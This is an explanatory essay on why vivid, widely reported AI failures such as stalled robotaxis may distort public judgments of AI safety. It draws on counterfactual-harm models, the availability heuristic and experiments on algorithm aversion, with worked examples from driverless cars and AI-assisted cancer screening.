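# Why salient AI failures may distort judgments about whether AI is safe

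## Failures, rates and the human baseline

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes over a task from people, such as driving a taxi or reading a medical scan, it makes some mistakes and prevents some that people would have made. The system's mistakes have victims, and reporters, courts and regulators can examine them one by one, but they cannot examine accidents that never happened. Anyone who judges the safety of AI by its salient failures, meaning the vivid and widely reported ones, therefore leaves out the harm it prevents. The evidence on how far this misleads people is mixed.

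During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, for example, traffic lights failed across a third of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless robotaxis (vehicles that do all the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising) stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. No vehicle crashed and no one was hurt, but videos of the stalled cars spread, local news covered the story and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, compares this with crashes involving human drivers, which kill roughly 115 Americans on an average day without making the news.

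The figure of 115 deaths a day is somewhat high for 2025. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates 36,640 deaths for the year, or about 100 a day, and 2,950 for December, or about 95 a day. A rate of 115 matches 2022 and 2023, when the roads were deadlier. The contrast still holds with the lower figure, but it cannot show which kind of driver is safer. Americans drove about 8.6 billion miles on an average day that December. By Slotkin's count in July 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven a little over 220 million miles in total, about a fortieth of that. Even if they drove no better than average, that distance would bring only two or three deaths at the 2025 national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles.

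### Terms for counting harm

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, scans read or conversations held. Dividing the number of harmful events by exposure gives the rate of harm, and without that rate nobody can tell whether a system is getting safer. The human baseline is the rate at which people cause harm when they do the same task under the same conditions.

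Most of the difficulty is in choosing the human baseline. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a generic national death rate as the target for a self-driving car, because the car operates in particular places and should be compared with similar human driving. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so whether a fleet looks safer than human drivers could depend on which state's rate is used. The paper would also count injuries, and perhaps property damage, alongside deaths. A regulator might also choose a stricter standard than the average driver, such as sober and alert drivers.

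Gross harm is all harm in which an AI system was involved, whatever would have happened without it. Net harm is gross harm minus the harm to expect had people done the same work:

net harm = gross harm − (human baseline × exposure)

A negative result means the AI system reduced harm. Displaced human error is the harm people would have caused if they had done the task instead of the AI system.

### An invented example

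Suppose people perform a task ten million times a year and cause 1,000 injuries, or one per 10,000 tasks. An AI system then takes over all of this work under the same conditions and causes 200 injuries a year. Of these, 140 result from mistakes that people also used to make, and the other 60 are of a kind that people never caused. Gross harm is 200 injuries a year, and net harm is 200 − 1,000, or −800.

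A newspaper reader sees the 60 strange injuries, more than one a week, and perhaps some of the 140. Each has a victim and an obvious culprit. Since people never caused injuries of this kind, the reader naturally compares the 60 with zero, and all of them look like pure loss.

A statistician who has both the exposure and the human baseline sees the injury rate fall from one per 10,000 jobs to one per 50,000. The 60 injuries still count toward the total and are still worth preventing, since without them the system would cause 140.

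No one can identify the people the system spared from injury, and those people don't know they were spared. If the 140 familiar injuries would have happened anyway, displaced human error is 860 injuries. It could be higher, because the system's familiar mistakes may hurt different people from those human workers would have hurt. In that case, the system spared up to 1,000 people and injured 200 who would otherwise have been fine. Net harm is −800 either way.

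If the system becomes popular and the following year does twenty million jobs that people would otherwise have done, gross harm doubles to 400, and the number of headlines roughly doubles too. Harm per exposure stays the same, and net harm improves to −1,600. Judged by incident counts alone, AI would seem twice as dangerous, even though its safety had not changed.

The comparison can also err in AI's favour if the human baseline of 1,000 injuries is too high. Suppose that figure came from people working in worse conditions than the system ever meets, and that people in the system's own conditions would have caused only 150 injuries. The system's 200 injuries in the first year would then be 50 more than people would have caused. For much of AI, no such baseline exists. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), drawing on an earlier safety report, lists scams, fraud,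 blackmail and non-consensual imagery among the harms already occurring, and notes that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. It advises public institutions not to dismiss such harms for lack of data or claim more certainty than the data allow.

### How examples stand in for rates

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that when people don't know how common something is, they often judge by how easily examples come to mind. They named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things come to mind more easily than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. A driver who has just passed an overturned car will, for a while, think an accident more likely, though the roads are as safe as before.

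In one of their ten studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters. Another study used recorded lists of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly said that the sex with the famous names had more names on the list.

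FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the letter result, from 2016, in which about 2,900 people tended to make the same error. The mechanism is less certain. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias could account for all of some 200 significant results on whether ease of recall itself affects people's judgments. This doubt may not matter much for AI failures. Someone who can recall five robotaxi mishaps and no averted crashes has a lopsided sample, whether their judgment rests on how easily the examples come to mind or on the examples themselves.

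In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) arranged 41 causes of death in 106 pairs. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair kills more Americans and how many times more. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents together, yet only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times deadlier than strokes. They also judged tornadoes to be deadlier than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people.

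Lichtenstein and colleagues then went through 184 days of a local newspaper. Homicides were 23 per cent less common than suicides, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides and gave them 15 times the space. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. In a last experiment, the researchers warned one group that publicity and memorable events could bias their answers, and asked them to resist this. Their answers were no better than those of people who had not been warned.

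In the 1970s, at least, people placed car crashes among the dramatic causes of death. Students who were given only the yearly number of electrocutions estimated road deaths at about 34,000. The true figure was about 55,000, but their estimate was still nearly six times what the general pattern of their answers would predict for a cause of that size. These results therefore don't fit a reading of the robotaxi story in which the stalled Waymo corresponds to the tornado and the ordinary crash to asthma.

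The claim that skewed news coverage skews people's beliefs is also less secure than its fame suggests. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 American data together with two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland, that used the same causes of death. The media over-represented dramatic causes in all three. People's estimates were skewed the same way only in the American data, and the evidence across the three datasets favoured no skew by about seven to one. The better predictor of people's estimates was how many deaths from each cause they could recall among the people they knew.

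Pachur leaves open whether coverage changes how risky a technology feels, as opposed to how often people think it kills. The result also may not carry over to AI. Most people know someone who has had a stroke, but hardly anyone has a friend who was injured by a driverless vehicle, and no one can name a friend who avoided injury because of one, so people may have little besides the news to draw on. This is a guess, since none of the three datasets covered a new technology.

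Availability can also leave people too calm. Tversky and Kahneman cite research in which flood plain managers treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about. Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), extend this idea to AI, suggesting that people may underrate the chance of an event that wipes out humanity because no one can remember one. They add that a company may persuade the public that its products are safe simply by repeating the claim. Davies and Roy-Stang derive these predictions from psychology and have not tested them. People may also neglect small, scattered harms, such as an AI system giving slightly worse advice to millions of people, much as they underrate deaths from asthma compared with deaths from tornadoes.

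### Three questions inside "is AI safe?"

Even a perfect estimate of net harm would not fully settle whether AI is safe. People who ask that question may want to know whether AI does less harm on average than people do, whether it could fail rarely but very badly, or whether its harm is acceptable given who bears it.

In *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Defant (2026) is concerned with the average and calls the human driver "the control group". When Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, Defant wanted to know how often it happened, how fast the company fixed it, and how the rate compared with that of human drivers, who do the same thing by the thousands. Officials in Austin reported further cases after a first software fix. Salient failures do the most damage to judgments about averages, because a single failure carries almost no information about an average unless we also know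 how much the system was used and how often humans fail in the same way.

A system with a good average record can still have a terrible worst case. Suppose the invented system, which injures 200 people a year, also has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that strikes everywhere at once and injures 100,000 people. Its expected harm is now 200 + 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,200 injuries a year, which is worse than the 1,000 that people caused. Yet the chance of getting through ten years without the fault is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, and in each of those years the statistics would show an 80 per cent improvement. Software can easily have shared faults of this kind, because a whole fleet can run the same flawed code. Defant describes a 2026 recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles after some had entered closed construction zones on freeways, with no crashes or injuries, and counts it as an advantage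 that one update can also correct a whole fleet.

It also matters who is harmed. Suppose that cyclists suffered 100 of the 1,000 injuries that people caused, and suffer 150 of the 200 that the AI system causes. Total injuries have fallen by 80 per cent, but injuries to cyclists have risen by half. *Positive Trust Balance* says a safety target should take into account increased risk to vulnerable road users. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) holds more broadly that a lower net risk than a human driver's is not enough to make a vehicle acceptably safe, and the complications it lists include risk transfer, negligence and equity. An average leaves out negligence, for example, but a company that knew of a fault and left it in place bears some responsibility even if its fleet is safer than human drivers overall.

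Heavy coverage of the 60 strange injuries can lead people to misjudge the average risk. Correcting that error would not settle whether the software has a shared fault that has not yet appeared, or whether it is fair for cyclists to be harmed so that everyone else benefits.

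## A model of why prevented harm goes unnoticed

People have a reason to investigate an injury, but nothing prompts them to look for someone who avoided one. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) builds this difference into a model of how organisations decide whether to use AI. Lehner and Yeo, who work at the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, argue that a clinic can end up worse off by using an AI system that helps its patients. The clinic can reject such a system even if it calculates correctly, so the model doesn't depend on the kind of error people made when they misjudged the frequencies of tornadoes and asthma.

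### Eight possible cases

Lehner and Yeo's running example is a clinician who reads scans for cancer with the help of AI. An ordinary table of her results has four cells, since the patient either has cancer or doesn't, and the clinician either reports it or doesn't. Lehner and Yeo split each cell in two, by whether she would have reported cancer without the AI.

The AI makes no difference in four of the resulting eight cells. The other four contain the counterfactual hits and misses. A counterfactual hit is a good outcome that would not have occurred without the AI, such as detecting a cancer that the clinician would have overlooked alone. A counterfactual miss is a bad outcome that would not have occurred without the AI, such as overlooking a cancer because the AI misled her. Preventing a false alarm that she would have raised alone is also a hit, and causing one that she would not have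 raised is a miss.

| Patient has | Report with AI | Report without AI | Probability | Outcome utility | Counterfactual utility | Discovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | 0.135 | 2 | 0 | n/a |
| Cancer | Cancer | Clear | 0.025 | 2 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Cancer | Clear | Cancer | 0.01 | −10 | −30 | 0.8 |
| Cancer | Clear | Clear | 0.03 | −10 | 0 | n/a |
| No cancer | Cancer | Cancer | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | n/a |
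| No cancer | Cancer | Clear | 0.07 | −1 | −2 | 0.1 |
| No cancer | Clear | Cancer | 0.09 | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |
| No cancer | Clear | Clear | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | n/a |

Lehner and Yeo invented all these numbers to illustrate the method. A fifth of their patients have cancer, for instance, far more than in ordinary screening.

The outcome utility is the value of a result, however the clinician arrived at it. A correct all-clear is worth 1 and a missed cancer −10, largely because missed diagnoses lead to malpractice suits. The counterfactual utility is the extra credit or blame that follows when people learn that the AI made the difference. Lehner and Yeo justify the −30 for a cancer missed because of the AI with a hypothetical case. The patient's cancer gets worse, and the clinic's reviewers decide that the clinician would have caught it alone. They reprimand the clinician for deferring to the AI, and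 the patient sues with the reprimand as evidence. A cancer found thanks to the AI earns 5 for the good publicity, which Lehner and Yeo consider generous.

The clinic receives this credit or blame only if someone notices that the AI made the difference. Lehner and Yeo set the chance of this, the discovery probability, at 80 per cent for cancers missed because of the AI, since a missed cancer routinely leads to a review. They set it at 1 per cent for cancers found because of the AI, since hardly anyone reviews a correct diagnosis.

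### Better for patients, worse for the clinic

The expected utility of using the AI adds two sums over the eight cells:

expected utility = Σ (probability × outcome utility) + Σ (probability × discovery probability × counterfactual utility)

With the AI, the clinician finds cancer in 0.16 of all cases, misses it in 0.04, raises a false alarm in 0.16 and gives a correct all-clear in 0.64. The first sum is therefore:

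(0.16 × 2) − (0.04 × 10) − (0.16 × 1) + (0.64 × 1) = 0.40

Without the AI, the corresponding shares are 0.145, 0.055, 0.18 and 0.62, and the result is 0.18. If we count only outcomes, the AI more than doubles the value of the service.

The second sum takes most of this away. Almost all of the loss comes from cancers missed because of the AI, which affect 1 per cent of patients and contribute 0.01 × 0.8 × (−30), or −0.24. The false alarms it causes contribute −0.014, while the cancers it finds add 0.00125 and the false alarms it prevents add 0.0045. The total is −0.24825, which leaves the clinic with 0.15175, nearly 16 per cent less than it had without the AI.

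The same table shows how the system would look to someone who hears only about the cases that people notice. Among 10,000 patients there are 1,150 hits and 800 misses, but people notice 150 of the misses and only 11 or 12 of the hits. Noticed misses therefore outnumber noticed hits by about 13 to 1. The contrast is starker for cancers alone. The AI finds 250 cancers that the clinician would have missed and causes her to miss 100, but people learn of about 80 of those 100 and only two or three of the 250.

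The clinic's loss is less robust than this lopsided record. It disappears if people discover fewer than about 71 per cent of the cancers missed because of the AI, if they notice about 6 per cent of the hits, or if the penalty drops from 30 to 26. If people were equally likely to discover all four kinds of case, the second sum would be positive, even with the penalty at 30. However, Lehner and Yeo oddly give a prevented false alarm the same credit as a cancer found, and without any credit for prevented false alarms, the sum would be negative.

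Another weakness is that Lehner and Yeo base the outcome utilities on what each result costs or earns the clinic, but treat the total as a measure of how patients fare. A patient would surely rate a missed cancer as far more than ten times as bad as a routine all-clear is good. Since the AI reduces missed cancers, a scale based on patients' interests would probably favour it more strongly and widen the gap between their interests and the clinic's. Lehner and Yeo also acknowledge that they have not derived their formula from the axioms of rational choice.

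### When misses stay hidden too

Discovery depends on both the system and how an organisation uses it. Lehner and Yeo consider COMPAS, a program that American courts and parole boards use to forecast whether someone will reoffend. Suppose a more accurate program replaces it. If the new program recommends parole for someone who then commits a serious crime, a reporter can run the old program and find that it would have recommended against release. If the new program recommends against parole for a dangerous person whom the old one would have recommended releasing, and that person stays in prison, no crime occurs and there is nothing to report. So every story about the new program is a bad one, however much better its forecasts are. If parole boards saw both forecasts side by side, some of the crimes would count against the old program too.

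COMPAS has largely avoided such stories, according to Lehner and Yeo, because nobody can reconstruct what a judge would have decided without it. Its counterfactual misses are therefore as hard to see as its hits. Lehner and Yeo expect something similar in scientific research, where a discovery that scientists miss because they relied on AI never appears. Noticed cases can thus make an AI system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on which of its effects lead someone to compare the decision with the alternative.

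Lehner and Yeo also ran simulations with 42 adjustable settings, and found that the ways of using AI that help patients most can be the worst for the clinic. In one simulation, clinicians accepted the AI's answer whenever it was confident and otherwise read the scan alone. Patients did best when the AI and the clinicians tended to make different mistakes, because each could make up for the other's weaknesses. But those differences also produced more cases in which the AI was wrong and the clinician alone would have been right, and the clinic paid for those cases.

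When the simulated clinicians accepted only the AI's confident findings of cancer and ignored its all-clears, the clinic's losses almost disappeared, but the gain in outcomes fell by about 15 per cent, from 0.078 to 0.066. A clinic that arranges its work to avoid embarrassing misses may give up some of the benefit to patients. The simulations cannot show how much a real clinic would give up, because their results follow from settings that Lehner and Yeo chose.

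### Hindsight and overconfidence

The model so far assumes that reviewers are right whenever they blame the AI. In practice, they have to guess what the clinician would have reported without it, and they already know where the tumour is. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Lehner and Yeo describe a malpractice suit, unrelated to AI, over a cancer that a radiologist had missed. Experts for the defence argued that only someone who already knew the cancer's location could have spotted it, but the plaintiff was awarded more than $800,000.

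In the screening example, among 10,000 patients, the clinician misses 300 cancers that she would have missed without the AI too, three times as many as she misses because of the AI. Suppose that hindsight leads reviewers to blame the AI for 100 of those 300, and that people discover these cases as often as the misses the AI did cause. Noticed misses then outnumber noticed hits by 20 to 1 instead of 13 to 1, and the clinic's expected utility falls from about 0.15 to −0.09, although the quality of the readings hasn't changed.

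Overconfidence can also lead clinicians to undercount the AI's hits. A clinician who overrates her unaided skill will expect few cases in which the AI is right and she is wrong. When it helps her find a tumour, she may believe that she would have found it anyway and not count it as a hit. Lehner and Yeo infer both effects from research on expert judgment in general, without measuring them in clinicians who use AI. They conclude that a clinic that relies on its experts' estimates will probably count too many misses and too few hits.

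### Defining the harm that AI adds

The phrase "because of the AI" needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a standard account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They turn it into a formula:

harm = Σ P(y* | what happened) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that a chosen default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over all possible values of y*, each weighted by its probability given what happened. The maximum ensures that only outcomes better than the actual one add to the harm. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit. In a drug trial, the default action might be a placebo, and in the screening example it is the clinician's unaided reading.

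Richens and colleagues illustrate the point of the definition with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are the same, but half of the people killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first treatment, a preference that survival rates alone cannot explain.

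They also prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. If each missed cancer counts as a loss of 1 and false alarms are ignored, the AI's expected benefit in the screening example is 0.025 and its expected harm is 0.01. The difference of 0.015 equals the fall in missed cancers from 0.055 to 0.04. Gross harm is 0.04, because it includes both the 0.01 that the AI added and the 0.03 that the clinician would have missed anyway. Subtracting the human baseline of 0.055 gives a net harm of −0.015. Displaced human error is 0.025, the cancers found only because of the AI.

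People who think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one can give harm extra weight. Richens and colleagues do this by subtracting λ × harm from expected utility, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. With a benefit of 0.025 and a harm of 0.01, using the AI remains the better choice as long as an AI-caused miss counts for less than 2.5 times as much as an AI-found cancer. Lehner and Yeo's penalty of 30 also gives extra weight to harm, but the clinic incurs it only when someone discovers the harm.

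### How much error rates can settle

Suppose researchers run a large trial that randomly assigns clinicians to read each patient's scan with or without the AI. Clinicians miss cancer in 0.04 of cases with the AI and 0.055 without it, so the AI's net harm is −0.015. The researchers cannot tell how much of the 0.04 the AI caused, because no patient receives both readings.

The share of missed cancers that the AI caused could be zero, if clinicians who use it miss only cancers that they would also have missed alone. It could be as high as 0.04, if they would have caught every one of them alone. Lehner and Yeo's figure of 0.01 is one choice within that range. If the chance of missing a given cancer with the AI had nothing to do with the chance of missing it without, the figure would be 0.029. The clinic's expected utility swings widely across the range, even if the false-alarm figures stay the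 same:

| | AI causes none of the misses | Lehner and Yeo's figures | AI causes all of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed with AI | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cancers missed without AI | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Missed because of AI | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Found because of AI | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Clinic's expected utility | 0.39 | 0.15 | −0.57 |

Studying more patients would not narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data from a perfect experiment cannot determine the fraction of people a change has harmed, except when the outcome is already certain. Kallus also derives the tightest limits the data can set. The fraction harmed is at least the drop in the success rate, if there is one, and at most the old success rate or the new failure rate, whichever is smaller. Here the success rate rises from 0.945 to 0.96, so the lower limit is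 zero and the upper limit is the new failure rate of 0.04.

Knowing more about each patient can bring the limits closer together. Suppose half of the cancers missed with the AI are of a type that clinicians working alone never find. The AI cannot have caused those misses, so the upper limit falls to 0.02. Breaking the results down by kind of scan can also raise the lower limit. If clinicians did worse with the AI than without it on one kind of scan, the AI must have harmed some of those patients, even though it helped on average.

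Assumptions can narrow the range further. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) assume a particular correlation between a person's outcomes under two actions and recommend repeating the analysis with other plausible values. In screening, a strong positive correlation would mean that tumours that are hard to see without the AI remain hard to see with it, so harm would be near the bottom of the range. Li and colleagues also distinguish between how often people are harmed and how much they lose, which matters when some errors are trivial and others fatal.

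Another way is to design the system so that its possible harms are easier to trace. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study software that gives an expert a shortlist of answers and requires her to choose from it. They assume that shortening the list never turns a correct choice into a wrong one if the right answer stays on it. The software can then do harm only by leaving out an answer that the expert would have got right alone. Researchers can count such cases from experts' unaided answers before anyone uses the software. No experiment can test the assumption, because it concerns what the same expert would have done in the same case with a different list. They also offer a weaker version that can be tested, but it only puts limits on the amount of harm. In data from two studies with human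 participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

The most direct approach is for the clinician to record her own reading before she sees the AI's. Lehner and Yeo note that the same clinicians can then supply both sets of data. Once the diagnosis is known, each patient goes into one of the eight cells. The extra reading takes time, and a clinician who knows the AI will check her work may read less carefully the first time, which would make the AI look more useful than it is.

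### Three treatments in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object to the concept itself. They imagine three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. There are six possible outcomes, from worst to best: death within a year, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, continued latent infection, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

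| Treatment | Outcomes for every six patients |
|---|---|
| None | 1 dies, 5 remain latently infected |
| Strong antibiotics | 3 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 3 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1 is cured without side effects |

Between a half and two-thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between a half and two-thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. By following her rule at each step, the doctor ends up with an option that is worse, by that same rule, than the one she started with.

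Sawant and Stensrud argue that the circle arises because the rule counts people and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so being saved from death counts the same as being spared nausea. They would instead give each outcome a value and call a treatment harmful if its average value is lower than that of standard care. This always gives a consistent ranking, and a trial can measure the average values without anyone knowing what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

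The ranking depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. When Sawant and Stensrud score the six outcomes 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. With scores of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. They point out that suitable values can produce any order of the three options, so the hard question is who sets the values.

A defender of counterfactual harm can reply that the definition by Richens and colleagues already includes the size of each loss. If benefit and harm have equal weight, benefit minus harm equals the difference in average value, which cannot produce a circular ranking. If harm has extra weight, the ranking stays consistent as long as the default stays the same. Sawant and Stensrud's doctor changes her default after each trial. If she compared both drugs with no treatment, even her own rule of counting people would rank strong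 antibiotics first, no treatment second and weak antibiotics last.

For AI, unaided human work can serve as the fixed default. Sawant and Stensrud also accept that no circle arises when only two outcomes are possible and harm and benefit have equal weight. Their objection therefore doesn't affect a count of missed cancers with and without AI. It could matter to a hospital that compares several AI systems in pairs and grades outcomes on a scale with more than two levels.

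*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) responds directly to Sawant and Stensrud. It proves that preferences can depend on what would have happened and still satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including the one that forbids circular preferences. The preferences must cover the action taken together with the outcomes of all the available actions. The circle appears when someone treats separate pairwise comparisons of three treatments as a single ranking.

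Comparing all the options at once removes the circle, but the ranking of two options can then depend on a third. Suppose that a patient's outcomes under the three treatments are unrelated, and that each treatment's score is the average number of the other two that it beats. Giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics score 1.00 and weak antibiotics score 0.89. Strong antibiotics beat no treatment in a direct comparison but rank below it when weak antibiotics are included. The top-ranked option is also the one under which one patient in six dies, because the ranking still ignores the size of gains and losses.

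Average values also have a drawback, since they cannot distinguish between the two treatments with 80 per cent survival. Whether they should is a moral question, and the answer may depend on the setting. Koch and colleagues discuss an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which a rule that gives extra weight to some counterfactual outcomes ranks a one-in-six chance of death at Russian roulette above a one-in-seven chance, which is absurd. But Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release defendants or demand cash bail, where 83 per cent avoid rearrest after release and 86 per cent after bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14 per cent of defendants and causes one for 12 per cent. A judge could reasonably choose release to avoid harm that the court itself would cause.

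Even a judge with consistent preferences needs to know those two percentages, which depend on the assumption of independence. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show that without such assumptions, the expected loss from a decision can be calculated, even from randomised data, only if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible action's outcome. With two options, any such loss ranks them in the same way as some ordinary loss based only on what actually happens. So if a regulator is choosing between AI and unaided clinicians and wants to penalise AI-caused misses more heavily than other misses, the two error rates are not enough. The regulator also has to assume something about how the two readings are related, or have clinicians write down their own reading first.

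## Experiments on how people judge the same error by a machine and by a person

The clinic in Lehner and Yeo's model rejects a helpful AI system because people notice its mistakes and overlook its successes. Psychologists can remove that imbalance by attributing the same error to a machine in one description and a person in another, or by letting people watch both at work. If people still judge the machine more harshly, missing information cannot fully explain why. Some of these experiments measure whom people trust with the next task, and others measure blame for the error.

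### Losing trust in a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which trusting the wrong forecaster cost participants money. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read the application files of real students, which included details such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted how well each student later did, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same files.

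Some participants made 15 predictions and learned after each one how far off they were. Others watched the model make 15, a third group did both, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better choice for people in every group. But participants who had seen it make forecasts were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a person make forecasts. The model did better for 610 of them, yet those 610 were still among the least likely to choose it.

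Seeing their own errors had less effect on people's confidence than seeing the model's errors. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

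Dietvorst and colleagues named this pattern algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human to a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. In all four studies that had a control group, people who had seen neither forecaster were more confident in the model than in the human, so the aversion is not a general dislike of machines. People who had watched the model forecast rated the two about equally, and most people who rated them equally chose the human.

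The model's errors were large, which helps to explain the loss of confidence. Relying on it would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than two in ten of its predictions landed within five percentiles. Their own predictions would have earned them $1.38. Over 15 practice students, the model's advantage amounted to less than one successful prediction. Anyone who had expected a near-perfect model had good reason to think less of it after seeing its errors, but it was a mistake to switch to their own predictions, which were worse.

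In two further studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, the model's lead was much easier to see. People ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and were off by about eight places on average, compared with about four for the model. Those who had watched both forecasters were again less likely to choose the model, but the effect was weaker. Converted to a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 a complete one, it was about 0.38 in the first business school study and only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies. In the smaller airline study, it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better. Algorithm aversion may fade as a machine's superiority becomes obvious, but the weaker effect could also have another cause, such as the difference in participants, who came from an online platform in the airline studies and a university laboratory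 in the business school studies.

In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's, and those who had watched the model were again less likely to choose it. Overall, participants were more willing to choose the model's predictions over a stranger's than those in the first study had been to choose them over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose work the algorithm threatens to replace. If so, taxi drivers and radiologists may judge AI more harshly than their passengers and patients do.

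### When people prefer the algorithm

Many later experiments found the opposite preference. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews this work and reports that people tend to favour algorithms for numerical estimates, for tasks where they want objectivity, and when they worry that a person would treat them unfairly. People tend to avoid algorithms for matters of taste, when they consider their own case unique, and when they cannot see how the system reaches its answer. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the result to be tailored to the individual.

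Longoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Berger and others in which people were no quicker to abandon an erring algorithm than an erring person if the algorithm could learn from its mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Letting a radiologist overrule an AI system might therefore make her more willing to use it, but each time she wrongly overrules it, she makes an error that the system would have avoided.

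People's judgments also depend on the kind of mistake. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge an AI system by what would be easy or hard for a person. A person who fails at a simple sum will probably fail at a difficult one, but an AI system's abilities need not follow the same order. In laboratory experiments with school mathematics problems, participants still treated an AI's failures on problems that people find easy as highly informative about its overall performance.

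This could make the 60 strange injuries in the first section's invented example damage trust more than the 140 familiar ones. A car that stops at a dark junction has failed at something most drivers manage. An observer who ranks difficulty by human standards will conclude that the car is very bad in heavy traffic, though it may be better there than most drivers.

### From one AI system to the rest

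Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people abandon the forecaster that made the mistake. A single failure would have much wider effects if it also turned people against other systems. Longoni and colleagues studied this in government services, where an algorithm in Arkansas cut disabled people's hours of care without justification and a system in Michigan wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud.

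In 13 studies with a total of 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues told people about a failure by an algorithm or an official, then asked what they expected of another algorithm or official. People generalized more from one algorithm to another than from one official to another, an effect the researchers call algorithmic transference.

They attribute it to people's tendency to see other groups as more uniform than their own. When they asked 300 people to rate how far they belonged to the same group as various officials and algorithms, the ratings averaged 5.34 out of 7 for the officials and 1.86 for the algorithms. Their further studies support the idea that people generalise from one algorithm to another because they think algorithms are all alike.

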